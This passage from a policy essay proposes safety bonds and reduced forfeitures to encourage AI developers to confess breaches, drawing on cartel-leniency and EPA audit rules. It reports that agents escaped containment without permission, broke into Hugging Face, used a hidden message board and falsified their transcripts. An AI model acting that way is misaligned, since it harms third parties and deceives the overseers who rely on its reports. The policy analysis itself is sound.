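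The objection to this compromise is that a confession may explain emails that make little sense without it. The directive reduces this disadvantage for claimants by making a national authority's final finding of an infringement binding in that country's courts. American law instead rewards companies for helping claimants. A cartel member with leniency can limit its liability to ordinary damages, rather than the usual triple damages, if it cooperates satisfactorily with claimants.

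A bond agreement should follow the European distinction. It should shield the written confession, its drafts and any interviews the developer conducts to prepare it, but not test results, access logs or messages that staff wrote before the developer decided to confess. Attaching an old log to the confession should not protect the log. The adjudicator should publish the finding of breach, so that people the developer may have harmed at least know about it.

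But a contract can't bind investigators and plaintiffs who never signed it. They could still subpoena the confession, and a court might order its disclosure. Cartel applicants have often dealt with this risk by confessing orally, so that their lawyers create no document for a claimant to demand. Confessing orally to the adjudicator would help a developer in the same way. A legislature that required bonds could go further and protect the confession by statute.

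### Was OpenAI's July disclosure voluntary?

California's duty to report incidents apparently did not apply to the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Kodama and Chen list what the act covers: death or injury from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. Only the last comes close to describing this incident, since the agents falsified parts of their transcripts. Mission Local describes the act as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, but Kodama and Chen describe a narrower exclusion, for evaluations designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym was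 designed to measure hacking. The act's requirement that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk is a better argument for Snow's conclusion than the exclusion is.

If Snow is right, OpenAI disclosed its role even though SB 53 didn't require it to. But the disclosure probably wouldn't qualify for a reduced penalty under the Audit Policy's independence condition, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier and already had evidence pointing to OpenAI.

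Whether OpenAI reported promptly depends on the promise. The EPA's 21-day reporting period begins when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. For a promise to keep models off the internet, the period would have begun in late May, when staff saw agents getting out without permission, so a report on 21 July would have been about a month late. For a promise not to attack other companies, it would have begun around 20 July, when OpenAI found the link, and OpenAI reported the next day.

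OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary in that it confirmed its role before anyone forced it to, but it deserves only a small reduction. If Hugging Face's evidence had already raised the chance of proving a breach to 90 percent, the disclosure should reduce a $100 million forfeiture by about $10 million. Some reduction is still worthwhile, because giving none would encourage the next developer to say nothing and leave the victim to find the evidence.

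OpenAI has a better claim to credit for the May activity, which its staff described on 5 August, apparently before outsiders had discovered it. But that disclosure may have been incomplete. Mission Local reported in September that Reuters had tied OpenAI to another May incident, in which agents hijacked a German website. Whether OpenAI held something back depends on when it learned of that incident.

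### OpenAI's proposal to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which draws on a Politico report. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

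OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it, and Nathan Calvin of Encode found its account of that history "a little funny". He still welcomed the specific request, because policymakers are still getting used to the idea that a model can be dangerous before it is released. California's legislative session was about to end, and no such amendment is publicly known to have passed.

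The proposed definition would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It would less clearly have covered the agents' earlier activity inside OpenAI's systems, since using a hidden message board doesn't by itself compromise a third party. It wouldn't cover a skipped test, and SB 53 doesn't otherwise require a developer to report that it broke its own framework.

A broader duty to report breaches would still need a larger penalty for not reporting. If a breach has a 30 percent chance of being detected, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million adds only $300,000 to the expected cost of staying silent, which would not persuade a developer to give up a $100 million bond. A reduced forfeiture would be a much stronger incentive, so the contract should offer one even for breaches that the law requires the developer to report.

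The Audit Policy's rule against credit for violations found through compulsory monitoring would therefore work badly for a bond. The example bond requires the developer to keep test results, so a developer that noticed a gap in those results would get no credit for reporting it. If California adopted OpenAI's proposal, the same rule would deny credit for anything the new monitors found.

### Conditions for a reduced forfeiture

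The developer should have to repair the breach by withdrawing the model from wide use until the developer has run the missing test. The EPA's usual 60 days for correction would be too long for a model that might help someone build a weapon. A developer could try to meet this condition with a token test, so the test should meet the standard in the original commitment, and the adjudicator's inspector should confirm the result.

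Withdrawal is also a cost of confessing, and the forfeiture has to allow for it. Suppose withdrawing the model for two weeks costs $10 million, and a developer that somebody else exposes has to withdraw it too. At a 30 percent chance of exposure, silence costs an expected 0.3 × $110 million, or $33 million. A confession costs $10 million plus the forfeiture, so the forfeiture has to be below $23 million. The same calculation gives the limits at later stages, using assumed chances of proof:

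| When the developer reports | Chance of proof without the report | Expected cost of silence | Forfeiture must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any outsider has evidence | 30 percent | $33 million | $23 million |
| After an outsider has evidence, but before a claim | 60 percent | $66 million | $56 million |
| After a claim with strong evidence | 90 percent | $99 million | $89 million |

A forfeit that grows with delay discourages a developer from waiting to see whether anyone notices the breach. The contract also needs a definite deadline. Corporate Compliance Insights examined nine cases in which the Justice Department gave credit for timely disclosure and found a measurable period in only two. JD Supra's *One Policy For All* describes a 120-day window for companies to disclose after an internal whistleblower report. An untested AI model could reach millions of people in that time,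 so the EPA's 21-day limit is better.

The 21 days should begin when any employee or contractor has good reason to believe a breach occurred. Otherwise, managers could gain time by not asking. But if a junior employee kept the problem secret for a month, a strict cut-off would leave honest managers with no reason to report it. The contract could instead charge $18 million for a report within 21 days and add $200,000 for each later day, up to $22 million. Even the slowest report would then cost less than silence, as long as outsiders still had no evidence. Rewarding speed slightly weakens deterrence, since a prompt report would cost $28 million including the withdrawal, compared with $33 million for silence. But $28 million is still far more than the $10 million the developer gained by skipping the test.

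A complete report would name the test, the model version, the dates and the people who knew, and disclose every similar breach the developer could find with a reasonable search. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must update unresolved incident reports at least every four weeks and send a final report, with a root-cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The bond could use the same timetable, so that a developer can report quickly, before it has all the facts.

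The most likely abuse is that a developer admits to a minor breach, such as a missed deposit, which costs $500,000, to stop anyone from asking whether the test ran. If the adjudicator later finds that the developer knowingly left out a skipped test, the developer should lose the entire bond. If the omission was innocent and the developer corrects it promptly, it should keep the reduction. A developer could also hide a serious breach among hundreds of trivial ones, so each report should cover one breach and state the most serious consequence that the developer thinks possible.

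The duty to preserve records should begin on the date anyone first suspects a breach, because staff could otherwise delete the worst messages before reporting the rest. An inspector can compare the surviving logs with the deposited fingerprints, and the developer should have to explain any deletion after that date. A deliberate deletion should cancel the reduction in forfeiture, but an accidental one should not if outside evidence confirms it was an accident.

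Repeated breaches are harder to deal with. The EPA gives no reduction for a related violation at the same site within three years, so companies can't count on leniency every time. But a developer that faced full forfeiture for reporting a second breach would keep quiet. After the first report, the bond could require yearly inspections at the developer's expense. If these raised the chance of proving a breach to 60 percent, the developer could forfeit up to about $56 million for reporting a second one and still expect to lose less than by keeping quiet. The inspections should continue until the developer has gone three years without a breach, since Toffel and Short found no evidence that self-policing helped facilities with poor records.
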